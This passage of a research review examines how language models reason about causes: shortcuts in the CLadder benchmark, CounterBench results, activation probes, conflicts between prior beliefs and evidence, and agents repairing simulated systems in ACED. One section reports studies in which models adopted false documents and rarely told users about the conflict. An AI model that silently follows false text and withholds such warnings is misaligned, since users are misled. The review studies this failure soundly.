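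These results contradict the more reassuring conclusion that earlier work suggested. Jin and colleagues had found that scores barely changed when they replaced the nouns in CLadder with nonsense words. That test rules out reliance on familiar stories, but it keeps the numbers in the same order. A 2024 study by Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues had also ranked CLadder among the tests least open to shortcuts.

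### The shortcut gives the wrong sign in the treatment example

A model that uses the shortcut of comparing the first two numbers can give bad advice, because the comparison can make a helpful treatment look harmful. In the opening section's example, doctors gave a treatment mostly to severely ill patients. A CLadder-style question about it might give the overall recovery rates first (70% without treatment and 50% with it), then the rates for severe and mild cases, and then ask whether treatment increases the chance of recovery.

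| Method | Without treatment | With treatment | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the first two numbers | 70% | 50% | No |
| Adjust for severity | 55% | 65% | Yes |

The shortcut leads to advice against a treatment that works. It would give the right answer if the question instead began with the rates for severe cases, 30% without treatment and 40% with it. So a model that relied on the shortcut could change its advice when someone listed the same facts in a different order.

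Models rarely lose marks on CLadder for this mistake. The random forest got 96.8% of the questions about treatment effects right, so the first two numbers can seldom give a different answer from the true effect. A model could answer almost all of these questions correctly without ever adjusting for a confounder. To detect sign reversals, a test would need many questions in which the raw and adjusted comparisons have opposite signs.

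Even the June 2023 version of GPT-4 got 98.5% of these questions right. OpenAI trained that version before CLadder came out, so the model cannot have learned the shortcut from it. Comparing two nearby numbers is an obvious approach, and it is correct for questions without a confounder, like the one about irrigation.

Training can produce a cruder sign error. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested models trained on records of interventions that always raised the outcome, using CLadder cases with effects in both directions. When the change lowered the outcome, the models still predicted a rise 96.3% of the time, so they got the sign right in about half of all cases. A comparison model trained on observational data did not have this bias.

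The test was hard, since even an ideal reader of the same evidence would have gotten the sign of the effect wrong in 19% to 45% of cases. But that reader's mistakes would not have been almost all in one direction. If people mostly write about changes that worked, models could learn a milder version of the same bias from ordinary training text.

### Deleting the graph and the numbers

A model that reasons about causes should do worse without the causal information. Clarke and colleagues removed the sentences describing the causal graph, then the background conditions, then both. Across five leading models, accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

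This is good evidence that a CLadder score does not measure how well a model uses a stated graph. It is weaker evidence that the models cannot use one, because they may be able to guess the graph from common knowledge, such as the fact that irrigation affects soil moisture and not the reverse. They may also be able to infer the method from the numbers given. For example, if a question gives recovery rates for severe and mild cases along with the share of severe cases, a reader who has seen such problems before will know to take a weighted average.

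The most drastic deletions removed the first probability, the second probability, or all of them. Clarke and colleagues expected accuracy to drop to chance (50%), because nobody could calculate the answers any more. The models instead scored 11 to 21 points above chance, or roughly 61% to 71%.

A perfect reasoner would also have scored slightly above 50%, because the questions on collider bias don't depend on the numbers. Common sense could account for more of the excess, since most people would guess that irrigation helps crops. Learned patterns could too, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The models still gave the expected answer more often than the remaining text justified, and a person asking for advice would find it hard to tell such a lucky guess from a calculation.

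Clarke and colleagues also deleted single tokens from questions and asked GPT-5.2 each altered question 100 times. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" lowered accuracy from 100% to about 0%. The model got a nearly identical question right only 8% of the time, and deleting any one of several unimportant tokens raised that to almost 100%.

These swings occurred on questions that concern only how common an outcome is, which take arithmetic but no causal reasoning. GPT-5.2 was also apparently answering without reasoning first. In that mode it got 74.9% of such questions right, compared with 99.1% when it reasoned first. The swings may therefore come from the model guessing at arithmetic it had no room to work out.

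### Do shortcuts explain the high scores?

Clarke and colleagues conclude that models most likely score high because they saw CLadder data in training and learned its patterns. This is plausible, since the program and its questions have been public since 2023, many people have copied them, and more than 20 other studies have used them. Clarke and colleagues also cite a report by Jacqueline Maasch and colleagues that o4-mini produced text in CLadder's style without being asked for it. But the models' developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot confirm how much of CLadder it contains. Exposure and better reasoning would equally explain why scores rise from one model to the next.

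The audit's results by question type allow a sharper test. If shortcuts explained the scores, models should do best on the question types where the random forest does best.

| What the question is about | Random forest | GPT-5.5 without reasoning | GPT-5.5 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| How common an outcome is | 93.8% | 82.8% | 98.9% |
| Whether seeing one thing makes another more likely | 90.4% | 70.5% | 94.2% |
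| How learning of one cause changes the chance of another | 92.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% |
| Effect of a change on everyone | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| Effect on those who actually had the treatment | 99.0% | 81.6% | 88.6% |
| Whether to compare cases group by group or overall | 62.2% | 82.4% | 92.4% |
| Effect that bypasses an intermediate step | 81.2% | 80.2% | 89.6% |
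| Effect that passes through an intermediate step | 81.5% | 79.0% | 93.3% |
| What would have happened under fixed rules | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% |

The pattern does not fit. The forest is no better than a coin toss at the last type, where GPT-5.5 with reasoning scores 94.0%. It also does poorly on whether to compare cases group by group, which is exactly the decision that the treatment example turns on, and GPT-5.5 does well there. (CLadder produced only 74 different questions of that type, so those scores are rough.)

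The collider bias questions are stronger evidence that the models had not absorbed CLadder's patterns, because the shortcut for these questions is the easiest to learn and always gives the right answer. Models that had absorbed the patterns should have got nearly all of these questions right, but GPT-5.2 with reasoning got only 58.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning got 69.7%.

Reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score by 13 points with no change to the model or its training. The more natural explanation is that the model worked through the calculations, though reasoning might help a model apply a shortcut. GPT-5.5 also scored about the same on the hard version of CLadder (94.5%), where the usual signs are reversed, as on the easy version (94.2%), so it evidently wasn't relying on the usual signs.

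The audit shows that a program with no grasp of causes can score 87%, so high scores are poor evidence of causal reasoning. Models with high scores may still be able to reason about causes, but finding out requires a test that such a program would fail.

Researchers also classify the question types differently, which makes it harder to score interventions separately. Clarke and colleagues place the effect of a treatment on those who received it at the level of intervention, while *Caliper* (2026) places it at the counterfactual level. Pearl's definitions favour the counterfactual level, because the question is how people who had the treatment would have fared without it.

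### CounterBench as a different exam

Clarke and colleagues chose CounterBench, a test by Chen and colleagues with 1,200 questions about made-up events with names like Nuv and Druk. The correct answer is "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the other half. The events follow fixed rules, so the test involves no probabilities. Two doctoral students who specialised in causal inference answered 97.75% of a sample correctly.

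In one question, Nuv causes Druk, and Plog occurs if Druk does not. Plog causes Skrim, either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, Zimb causes Yurd, and Yurd causes Wrox. The model has to say whether Wrox would still occur without Nuv. The answer is "yes", because without Nuv there is no Druk, so Plog occurs and leads to Wrox through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd.

A model using CausalCoT answered "no". It drew an arrow from Druk to Plog, as the prompt required, and then assumed that without Druk there would be no Plog. All the arrows had the right causal direction, but the model got the sign of Druk's effect on Plog wrong, which an arrow does not show. Advice based on this answer would be to prevent Nuv in order to prevent Wrox, but following it would cause Wrox. In a sample of CausalCoT's errors, Chen and colleagues found that 86% were mistakes in working out the consequences and 12% came from misreading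 the causal relations.

On this test, all the commercial models that Clarke and colleagues tried scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. GPT-5.5 with reasoning, which had scored 94.7% on CLadder, got 50.3%. Clarke and colleagues read this as a failure to generalise, but other results on CounterBench make that doubtful:

| Model and method | Tested by | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | Chen and colleagues | 52.8% |
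| GPT-4o, CausalCoT | Chen and colleagues | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, a longer procedure that checks its own steps | Chen and colleagues | 89.4% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning, one-word answer | Clarke and colleagues | 50.3% |

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, also tested six leading models on CounterBench. The models scored from 77% to 86%. GPT-5.5 scored 83.6%, 33 percentage points higher than in the audit.

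The prompt probably explains part of this gap. Clarke and colleagues asked for one-word answers, so a model that does not reason first has no space to work through the rules. Chen and colleagues saw GPT-4o mini give the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees a score of exactly 50%. The prompt does not obviously explain the 50.3% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning, since that model could have worked through the rules before writing its one word. Until someone repeats the test with both set-ups, the chance-level scores are weak evidence that ability on CLadder does not carry over.

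CounterBench also seems to have shortcuts. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, scored 79.1% on it. The four open models that Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned on CLadder also improved on CounterBench, from about 50% to between 59% and 72% after 4,000 examples. They learned either a pattern that both tests share or something about following causal rules.

### Interventions on newly written causal models

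Tests that create new causal models don't rely on CLadder's templates, though they measure somewhat different skills. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), models read short computer programs and predicted the effect of a change. Reasoning models such as o4-mini were almost perfect when they were told the program's hidden value, which makes the task an intervention. They got less than half right when they first had to infer that value from what had happened, as a counterfactual requires. A model can therefore score low on a counterfactual test without being bad at predicting what a change will do.

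Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, found much lower scores on interventions. They had GPT-5 write structural causal models with one to ten variables as code, then asked other language models what would happen after someone set a variable. GPT-5.5 got 45.0% of these questions right when the variables had nonsense names and 61.3% when the variables were medical.

An answer counts as correct only if it gives the right value for every variable. If mistakes on different variables were independent, a language model that got each one right 85% of the time would score about 45% over this range of sizes. An adviser usually cares about one outcome, so the scores overstate how often a prediction of that outcome would be wrong. They still suggest that errors accumulate as causal systems grow. Familiar names may explain the higher score on the medical causal models, but those models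 also had different rules from the nonsense ones.

The best evidence that current models can handle confounders comes from CausalDS, in which models analyse data as well as reason about causes. Leban and colleagues found an average pass rate of about 95% on its confounding tasks, in both the realistic and hard versions. CLadder's shortcuts cannot explain these results, but the models differed in how accurately they estimated the size of the effect.

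The same models did far worse on "front-door" tasks, where measurements of an intermediate step make it possible to calculate an effect despite an unmeasured confounder. In the hard version, the average pass rate was 40.8%. GPT-6 Astra passed 86.7% of these tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 83.3% and the small open model Gemma 4 26B passed 4.2%. A common error was to conclude wrongly that the data could not determine the effect.

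## When the evidence contradicts what the model expects

When daycare centres in Israel began fining parents who picked up their children late, more parents came late. The usual explanation is that parents came to see the fine as the price of extra childcare and stopped feeling guilty. This result is a reason to hesitate before recommending fines for lateness, even though they sound sensible. A language model given this evidence has to set aside its prior expectation, the answer it would have given from its training alone.

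Evidence can also conflict with other evidence. Hospital records may show that patients who took a drug did worse, because doctors gave it to the sickest patients, while a randomised trial shows that the drug helps. A model given both has to use the right one to judge the drug's effect.

### Stories with unexpected causes

In *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o short stories that state a chain of causes, then asked whether one event in the chain causes another. The causal links came from CauseNet, a collection of causal claims from the web. About 5% of these links contradicted what the model expected. One chain, for example, leads from stream bank erosion to higher prices.

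| Stories | Plain question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read off the model's causal graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the web, expected links | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Sentences from the web, unexpected links | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |
| Sentences by a language model, expected links | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Sentences by a language model, unexpected links | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |

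For the last column, the model wrote down the causal graph of the story, and the researchers took the answer from the graph. The model had therefore extracted enough information from the story to answer, but when asked directly, it often answered from its expectations. In a related experiment, most of the benefit of using the graph disappeared when the model answered from both the story and its own graph.

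In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier. If asked whether the job made her happier, a model should answer "yes". Answering "no" denies an effect stated in the story, which is a different mistake from concluding that her happiness caused the stress.

### Reading a direction from the activations

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) looked for the missing information in the models' activations. It used 80 questions from the "anti-commonsense" part of CLadder and describes them as stories whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a world in which smoking prevents lung cancer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2025) instead describes these stories as ones in which CLadder has replaced one variable with an unrelated one, producing statements like "ear shape affects lung tar deposits". Such statements are odd, but they do not reverse a known effect.

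Ding and Zhang fitted a linear probe in four steps:

1. For each story, they wrote one question asking whether C causes E and another asking whether E causes C.
2. They ran the model on both and recorded its activations h at the last token of the prompt, just before it answers.
3. Using only stories that agree with common sense, they trained the probe to tell the two versions of the question apart.
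4. They applied the probe, without further training, to the anti-commonsense stories.

The experiment covered nine open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, seven of them from the Qwen2.5 family. The probe identified the causal direction that the story supports in 96.9% to 100% of cases, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. The largest model did no better than several of the small ones.

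Several controls make it unlikely that the probe succeeded by chance. Probes trained on random labels scored 64% to 69%. The real probe still scored at least 91.9% at two layers chosen in advance. Passing the intermediate activations straight to the part of the model that chooses the next word gave the right answer only 50% to 58% of the time, so the information was not yet in the form of an answer.

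Ding and Zhang conclude that the models encode the right causal direction but fall back on common sense when answering yes-or-no questions. There are reasons in their own tables to doubt the claim about common sense.

### Did common sense cause the wrong answers?

The correct answer was "yes" for 47.5% of the 80 questions. Two of the models answered "yes" to every question and so scored 47.5%, and the largest answered "yes" to 92.5%. A habit of answering "yes" explains these scores, even if common sense had no influence on the models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored only 53.7% on stories that agree with common sense, compared with 50.0% on the odd ones. If common sense had misled it, it should have done well on the stories that agree with common sense.

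Ding and Zhang also asked about the odd stories in other ways, with more informative results. In each case below, the right answer is that C causes E.

| Question about the story | Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Did C cause E? | 26.3% | 68.8% |
| The same, with the word "real" added | 11.3% | 23.7% |
| Which is right, C → E or E → C? | 98.8% | 100% |

The models almost never reversed cause and effect when they had to choose between the two directions. Their mistake was to answer that C did not cause E at all. The question is also ambiguous. If a story says that ear shape affects lung tar and the question is whether ear shape is a real cause, "no" is a sensible answer about the actual world. Worked examples showing that answers should follow the story raised the smaller model's score on this question from 11.3% to 78.7%.

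The model's expectations may still contribute to these denials, but the evidence is weak. A version of the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction training correctly answered "Did C cause E?" for 31.2% of the odd stories and only 38.8% of the ordinary ones.

The strictest test used new stories that separate direct causes from common causes and from correlation alone. The probe and the 14-billion-parameter model's answers were both right every time, so the model did not mistake a confounder for a cause, but there was also no gap between the probe and the answers to explain. When Ding and Zhang left two of the six kinds of story out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of them fell to 8.3%, though the model still answered correctly.

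Ding and Zhang acknowledge that in the main experiment the label the probe learned was partly confounded with the format of the question. The probe also depended on wording. When they trained it on one phrasing and tested it on another, its accuracy averaged 67.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Deleting and copying activations

Ding and Zhang altered the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to test whether it uses the information the probe detected.

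They found the direction v in which the activations for "C causes E?" and "E causes C?" differ most, and deleted it by replacing each activation vector h with h − (v·h)v, where v has length 1. They measured the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions. The divergence is zero when p and q are identical. Deleting v reduced it by 96.3%, while deleting a random direction barely changed it.

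This shows that the model uses v to tell the two questions apart, but not that v represents causal direction. Since v is by definition the main difference between the two sets of activations, removing it should make the outputs more alike whatever it represents. Removing everything a linear probe could use to recognise the label reduced the divergence by only 21.6%, so much of the effect of deleting v may come from removing information other than causal direction.

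In the copying experiment, Ding and Zhang took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the activations at the last token with those from a common-sense question that the model had answered correctly. The model then got 24 of the 42 right, compared with 13 when the activations came from a random question. They take this as evidence that the copied activations contain enough information to correct the answer.

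A simpler explanation is possible. The activations were copied at the model's last layer, and the next word depends only on those activations, so the model should just repeat its answer to the other question. In that case, 24 out of 42 may be how often the two questions had the same correct answer. Copying at an earlier layer, where the model still has to combine the activations with the rest of the story, would be a better test.

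### Newer models and false documents

The nine models are from 2024 or earlier, and in the main test they had to answer at once with "yes" or "no". Vamosi tested two reasoning models from 2025 on all 10,112 original CLadder questions. Qwen3-32B scored 85.0% on common-sense stories and 84.7% on anti-commonsense ones. A smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.6% and 79.4%. Vamosi warned the models in the prompt that correct answers might contradict common sense, which may have helped. Still, the similar scores suggest that models that reason before answering can follow a story that contradicts common sense.

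Recent models often make the opposite mistake and believe a false text. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models. They selected 86 exam questions on health, psychology and economics that all five models could answer reliably, then wrote realistic documents that argued for a wrong answer.

On multiple-choice versions of these questions, the models usually adopted the document's answer, though GPT-5.4 and Claude did so less often than the others. Across these and two older sets of questions, only about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the open models mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in their answers. The models also warned users less often about more plausible documents, which are the ones users most need to be warned about.

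Luo and colleagues labeled some of the conflicts "direct reversal of causal direction." But their main results group the questions by subject, so they do not show whether models accept reversed causal claims more readily than other false claims.

How certain a model is of a fact helps explain why it follows some texts that contradict it and ignores others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) examined cases in which a text conflicts with the model's own answer. A Llama model followed the text 84.6% of the time when it was least certain of the fact and 53.8% when it was most certain. If the same holds for causal claims, a model would be less likely to follow a new study that corrects a widespread belief about a common drug, and a single false page could change its advice about a rare one.

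### Policies with surprising results

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (Yanjie He, 2026) tested models on 40 real policies with published effects, including the daycare fines. The prompts did not contain the results, so the models had to recall or predict them. The conflict is therefore between what a model may have read about a policy and what sounds plausible.

For 26 of the policies, the models had to say whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or stayed about the same without the policy. Eight of these policies had surprising results. Two models from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2) and two from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5) answered each question ten times with each of five prompts.

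Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy was about the same for obvious results (68.2%) and surprising ones (69.0%). But asking the models to think step by step helped more with obvious results, raising accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, compared with 13.8 points for surprising ones. In the paper's statistical model, reasoning multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 17 for obvious results and about 5 for surprising ones.

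According to the paper, the models' reasoning starts from the intuitive answer and only partly overcomes it. This may be true, but the wording of the questions probably also caused errors. The models had to say what would have happened if the policy had *not* existed. For the daycare fines, the right answer is that lateness would have decreased. A model that knows the fines increased lateness but overlooks the "not" will answer "increase" and be marked wrong. Such slips would affect obvious and surprising results alike, which fits the equal averages. Reasoning in writing would help a model avoid them.

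The wrong answers often reversed the direction of the effect. When the correct answer was "increase", 72% of the wrong answers were "decrease" and the rest were "no significant change". Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on surprising results only from 69.0% to 71.9%, so a user who asks again will usually get the same mistake.

The models did worst on two policies. They were right 39% of the time about the daycare fines and 38% of the time about laws that let people carry concealed guns, which the study counts as increasing violent crime. Researchers still dispute the effect of the gun laws, and a political slant in the models could also affect the answers. Because the study has only eight surprising policies, these two have a large effect on the average.

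The models also differed widely. When the correct answer was unintuitive, GPT-5.2 gave it 94.5% of the time, Sonnet 73.5%, Opus 64.8% and GPT-4.1 43.2%.

An opinion in the prompt lowered accuracy more than a surprising result did. When the prompt mentioned analysts who believed the policy had no effect, accuracy on the 26 policies fell from 72% to 34.2%. Telling the model it was an experienced econometrician also lowered accuracy, to 53.3%, mainly because it then answered "no significant change" too often.

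### Observational against interventional records

*Evidence-Type Competition* examines the other kind of conflict, where observational and interventional data imply opposite effects. It uses small models trained from scratch on artificial data, so they have no knowledge of drugs or daycare centres that could influence their answers.

The data come from randomly generated structural causal models, which the paper calls worlds. Each of the 50 test worlds contains a hidden confounder Z that affects X and Y:

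X = 0.9A tanh(Z) + 0.44U<sub>1</sub>

Y = −0.9B tanh(Z) + C tanh(X) + 0.3U<sub>2</sub>

Here A, B and C set the strength of each effect, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub> are random noise, and tanh keeps its result between −1 and 1. For example, X could be the dose of a drug, Y the patient's health and Z the severity of the illness. Sicker patients get higher doses and have worse health, so dose and health correlate negatively, even though raising the dose improves health. In all the test worlds, X and Y correlate negatively but X has a positive effect on Y.

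The model reads a few records from a world and predicts what Y would be if someone set X to each of five values. An observational record lists the values of all the variables on one occasion, and an interventional record lists them after someone has set X. The researchers fitted a line through the five predictions. A line that clearly rises has the correct sign, one that clearly falls has the sign reversed, and a nearly flat one means the model predicted almost no effect.

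They trained a separate model with 25.7 million weights for each kind of prompt:

| Records in the prompt | Correct sign | Almost no effect | Reversed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Four observational, two interventional | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

When there is a hidden confounder, a reader cannot determine the sign of the effect from observational records, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the negative correlation. The 29 reversals in the top row therefore do not show poor reasoning about the records. The four reversals in the bottom row are about as many as random noise would produce, because even a perfect reader of the same kind of records would get the sign wrong about 9% of the time.

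The mixed prompts are the real test of conflict because they include interventional records, which the model could have used to estimate the effect. When the researchers removed the observational records from these prompts, the same model got the sign of the effect right in 7 of 9 worlds, and the average slope of its predictions rose from slightly negative to 56% of the true value. The model had therefore learned to use interventional records, but it used them poorly when the prompt also contained observational ones.

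Raising the number of interventional records from two to four left the result at 18 correct signs and 19 reversals, so a lack of these records was not the reason. Adding observational records gradually made the model less accurate. In 37 worlds where the prompt contained four interventional records, the model got 31 signs right with one observational record, 22 with two and 17 with four. Reversals rose from 1 to 3 to 11.

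Another test kept the observational lines in the prompt but changed their numbers. In 33 worlds, there were 9 reversals with the true numbers, 6 with records from an unrelated world, and 1 with zeros. The reversals therefore came from the content of the records rather than the longer prompt, and even irrelevant numbers caused some.

To locate the problem, the researchers ran the model with zeros in the observational records, then copied the activations at those positions into a run with the true numbers. In the first seven of the model's eight layers, this reproduced most or all of the difference between the two runs, while copying activations at other positions had little effect. The misleading information apparently stays at the positions of the observational records until the last layer, where the model uses it to answer.

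In a typical training world, only a small share of the variable pairs had the hidden confounder, so a correlation usually gave the right sign. This explains why a model would learn to rely on correlations. The test worlds are the cases where relying on them fails.

Larger models trained in the same way, with 0.93 billion weights, showed a similar contrast. One model, with mixed records, reversed the sign in 14 of the 44 worlds for which it gave a readable answer, or 32%. The other, with interventional records only, reversed it in 3 of 50, or 6%. But the larger models were worse overall, getting only 12 and 14 signs right respectively, mostly because they predicted almost no effect. The researchers don't know whether this was due to too little training or an unsuitable recipe, so it is weak evidence about what happens as models grow.

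Mixed records can also hinder learning. In another variation, the researchers retrained the small models on worlds in which effects could be positive or negative. On new worlds of this kind, the model that read only interventional records predicted slopes averaging 74% of the true size. The model that read mixed records predicted almost no effect on average, so it had not learned to use the interventional records.

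### What the wrong answers have in common

Both kinds of conflict can produce a wrong answer even when the prompt contains the information needed for a right one. GPT-4o could draw the causal graph of a story and still answer a question about it wrongly. The small model could read interventional records and still follow the correlation. In both cases, the researchers found the unused ability by changing the task. This is stronger evidence than a probe's success at extracting the information, because a correct graph or prediction shows that the model itself can use it.

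A model that rejects a real effect because it seems implausible would fail to recommend something that works. A model that follows the correlation instead of the trial would recommend the opposite of what works, such as lowering a dose that should be raised. *Evidence-Type Competition* calls this second error one of causal direction, but a confounder leads the model to reverse the sign of the effect, not to swap cause and effect.

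The remedies differ too. When a story contradicts the model's expectations, the user can ask for the causal graph and take the answer from it. When trial data conflict with observational records, the user can have the model analyse the trial separately before it sees the records.

No published experiment appears to have given a leading model observational and interventional records in which the same effect has opposite signs. The results from the small models may not carry over, because leading models are trained on text about confounding and can write code to analyse the two sets of records separately. It is also unknown whether leading models encode causal directions that don't appear in their answers, since only the developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini can probe those models' activations.

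This behaviour is easy to test without examining the model's internals. Researchers could give a model trial results and conflicting hospital records, then ask whether to prescribe the drug. They would repeat the question with the same numbers for a drug known to help, one known to harm and one with an invented name. If the recommendation changed with the name, the model would be relying on its expectations. They would also repeat it without the hospital records, and if that changed the recommendation, the model would be letting the correlation in those records override the trial.

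## Running experiments and recommending a repair

The engineer with the slow server could test whether more memory helps by adding some and watching the result. A language model can do the same, rather than guess from correlations, if it works as an agent, meaning that software carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the whole process, from the first measurement to a recommendation that the researchers then tried out in a simulation. It has two suites: in ACED-REPAIR, an agent has to repair a failing system, and in ACED-QUERY, it answers specific causal questions about a system it can experiment on.

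### A greenhouse with a low yield

In one repair task, a greenhouse's yield has fallen to about 690 grams per square metre a week. The agent reads a report that lists about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, with their usual levels. It does not see the structural causal model that determines the yield. In that model, the greenhouse waters its plants about 12 times a day, but the best setting is 25.6. The wrong setting keeps the plants from taking up a nutrient, which damages their leaves and lowers the yield.

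Irrigation is a lever, the paper's term for a control that acts on the cause of the problem. Other controls and signals could mislead the agent:

- Three treatments relieve the leaf damage but leave its cause in place.
- Three controls lower the yield if the agent sets them too high.
- Canopy temperature and soil moisture correlate with the yield only because of a confounder, the group in which the crop was planted.

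The agent has 15 experiments and 32 turns. On each turn it can measure 400 units as they currently run, set any combination of controls on 400 fresh units, run code on the data so far, or give its final answer. The answer consists of recommended settings and a causal account. In the account, the agent names the signal that marks the hidden cause and the signals that correlate with the outcome only through a confounder, and states whether each lever raises or lowers the outcome.

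The tasks cover ten kinds of system, including hospital wards and data centres. The controls have realistic names, but the researchers assigned their causal roles at random, so irrigation may affect the outcome in one greenhouse and do nothing in another. Random assignment ensures that a successful repair comes from the experiments. It also makes the test harder than many real repairs, where knowledge of greenhouses would help an agent decide what to try first.

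### Scoring the recommendation

After the agent answers, a program runs the hidden model with the recommended settings. Let U(a) be the expected value of the true objective after intervention a, U(∅) its value if nobody changes anything, and a* the best repair that a search with access to the hidden model can find. The benefit recovered is

B(a) = max(0, [U(a) − U(∅)] / [U(a*) − U(∅)])

The best repair scores 1, and a repair passes if it scores at least 0.9. Watering the greenhouse 25.6 times a day raises a typical unit's yield from about 690 to 1,040. If that is the best repair, a recommendation has to raise the yield to at least about 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 to pass, so the agent needs both the right control and roughly the right dose.

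A recommendation that makes things worse scores 0, the same as doing nothing, so the scores do not show how many failed recommendations would have caused harm. That number would have been useful for measuring sign reversals.

A separate check grades the causal account, with a pass mark of 0.8. A run is accepted only if both the repair and the account pass.

### How often the repairs worked

Chen and colleagues tested 12 models on 54 tasks, six for each of nine causal structures. The three leading models did every task three times. GPT-6 Astra recommended a working repair in 53% of runs, GPT-6.1 Sol in 44% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 38%. Their acceptance rates were lower, at 43%, 32% and 17% respectively. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.8-27B, repaired 15% of the systems, and no other open-weight model repaired more than 7%.

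The next table gives the percentage of systems repaired for each structure. The figures for Opus come from a larger set of 540 tasks.

| What makes the task hard | What a working repair needs | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A confounder makes a harmless signal look like the cause | Change the setting that causes the loss | 61 | 61 | 53 |
| The records leave out some cases | Compare experiments instead | 56 | 50 | 58 |
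| The correlation has the wrong sign | Move the lever the other way | 56 | 39 | 38 |
| Only one control reaches the hidden cause | Find that control and its dose | 83 | 61 | 65 |
| One control improves only the reported outcome | Ignore that control | 78 | 72 | 72 |
| The lever works only within a range of doses | Find the range | 72 | 61 | 37 |
| Two controls work mainly together | Combine them | 61 | 50 | 3 |
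| There are two separate causes | Fix both | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| A treatment helps some units and harms others, and there is a second cause | Treat only the right units and fix the second cause | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The tasks where the correlation has the wrong sign are closest to the earlier example of a treatment that doctors gave mostly to severely ill patients. An agent that follows the records in these tasks turns the right control the wrong way. Astra repaired 56% of these systems, Sol 39% and Opus 38%. On the other five structures with a single cause and a single lever (all the remaining rows except the last three), they averaged 70%, 61% and 57%, which is 14 to 22 percentage points higher.

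Some of that drop may be chance, at least for the two GPT models, because each of their figures comes from only 18 runs. Opus also did just as badly when the difficulty was finding the right dose. A failed repair in a wrong-sign task also does not prove that the agent turned the control the wrong way, since it may never have found the control.

The last two rows show a much larger weakness. When a system has two causes, fixing only one recovers part of the loss and usually misses the pass mark. Opus worked out exactly which units to treat in three of its 60 subgroup tasks, but each time it left out the repair for the second cause. Such advice is incomplete, but its causal direction may be correct. Treating every unit would be a sign reversal for the units that the treatment harms, but the paper doesn't report how often agents recommended that.

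### How much the wrong direction costs

Because every experiment runs on the hidden model, the researchers could grade each one as if it were the final recommendation. These grades show how far an agent got before it failed. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached each step, counting only the first run of each model. "Direction" here means whether the agent turned a control up or down, so a mistake at this step is about the sign of an effect.

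| Model | Tested a lever on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working repair | Recommended a working repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 67 | 63 | 33 | 33 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 |
| All 12 models | 55 | 49 | 20 | 20 |

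Across all models, 80% of runs never tried a working repair. The direction step accounts for about 8% of these failures, or 6% of all runs. Far more runs failed earlier, because the agent never tested a lever on its own (45% of all runs), or later, because it never found the right dose or combination (29%). Direction accounts for about a tenth of Astra's failures and about a quarter of Opus's.

An agent can get a lever's direction wrong only if it tests the lever. Among the runs that tested one, about 11% missed the helpful direction (5% for Astra and 25% for Opus).

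These rates depend on which tasks the researchers chose. The correlation has the wrong sign by design in only one of the nine structures, though it can also mislead when the records leave out some cases. If all 6 points came from the wrong-sign tasks, agents would have missed the helpful direction in about half of those tasks. The paper does not break the steps down by structure, so it is unclear whether they did.

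Exactly what the second step measures is also unclear. The figure's label refers to the lever that the agent tested, but the text describes testing "every lever" in the helpful direction. If the step requires testing every lever, some of the 15 points that Opus lost could come from tasks with two levers, where the agent tested only one.

The trace also doesn't show why an agent skipped the helpful direction. The agent may have trusted a misleading correlation, misread a noisy result, or used its experiments on something else. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it would take further controlled experiments to distinguish failures of causal reasoning, statistics and search.

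Once agents had run a working repair, they recommended it 95% of the time, but only 55% of the working repairs came with a correct causal account. Errors in the accounts included wrong signs, wrong markers and incomplete lists of misleading signals.

### A short script does nearly as well

The researchers also wrote a simple procedure with no language model in it:

1. Measure one batch of units and rank every control by how strongly it correlates with the outcome.
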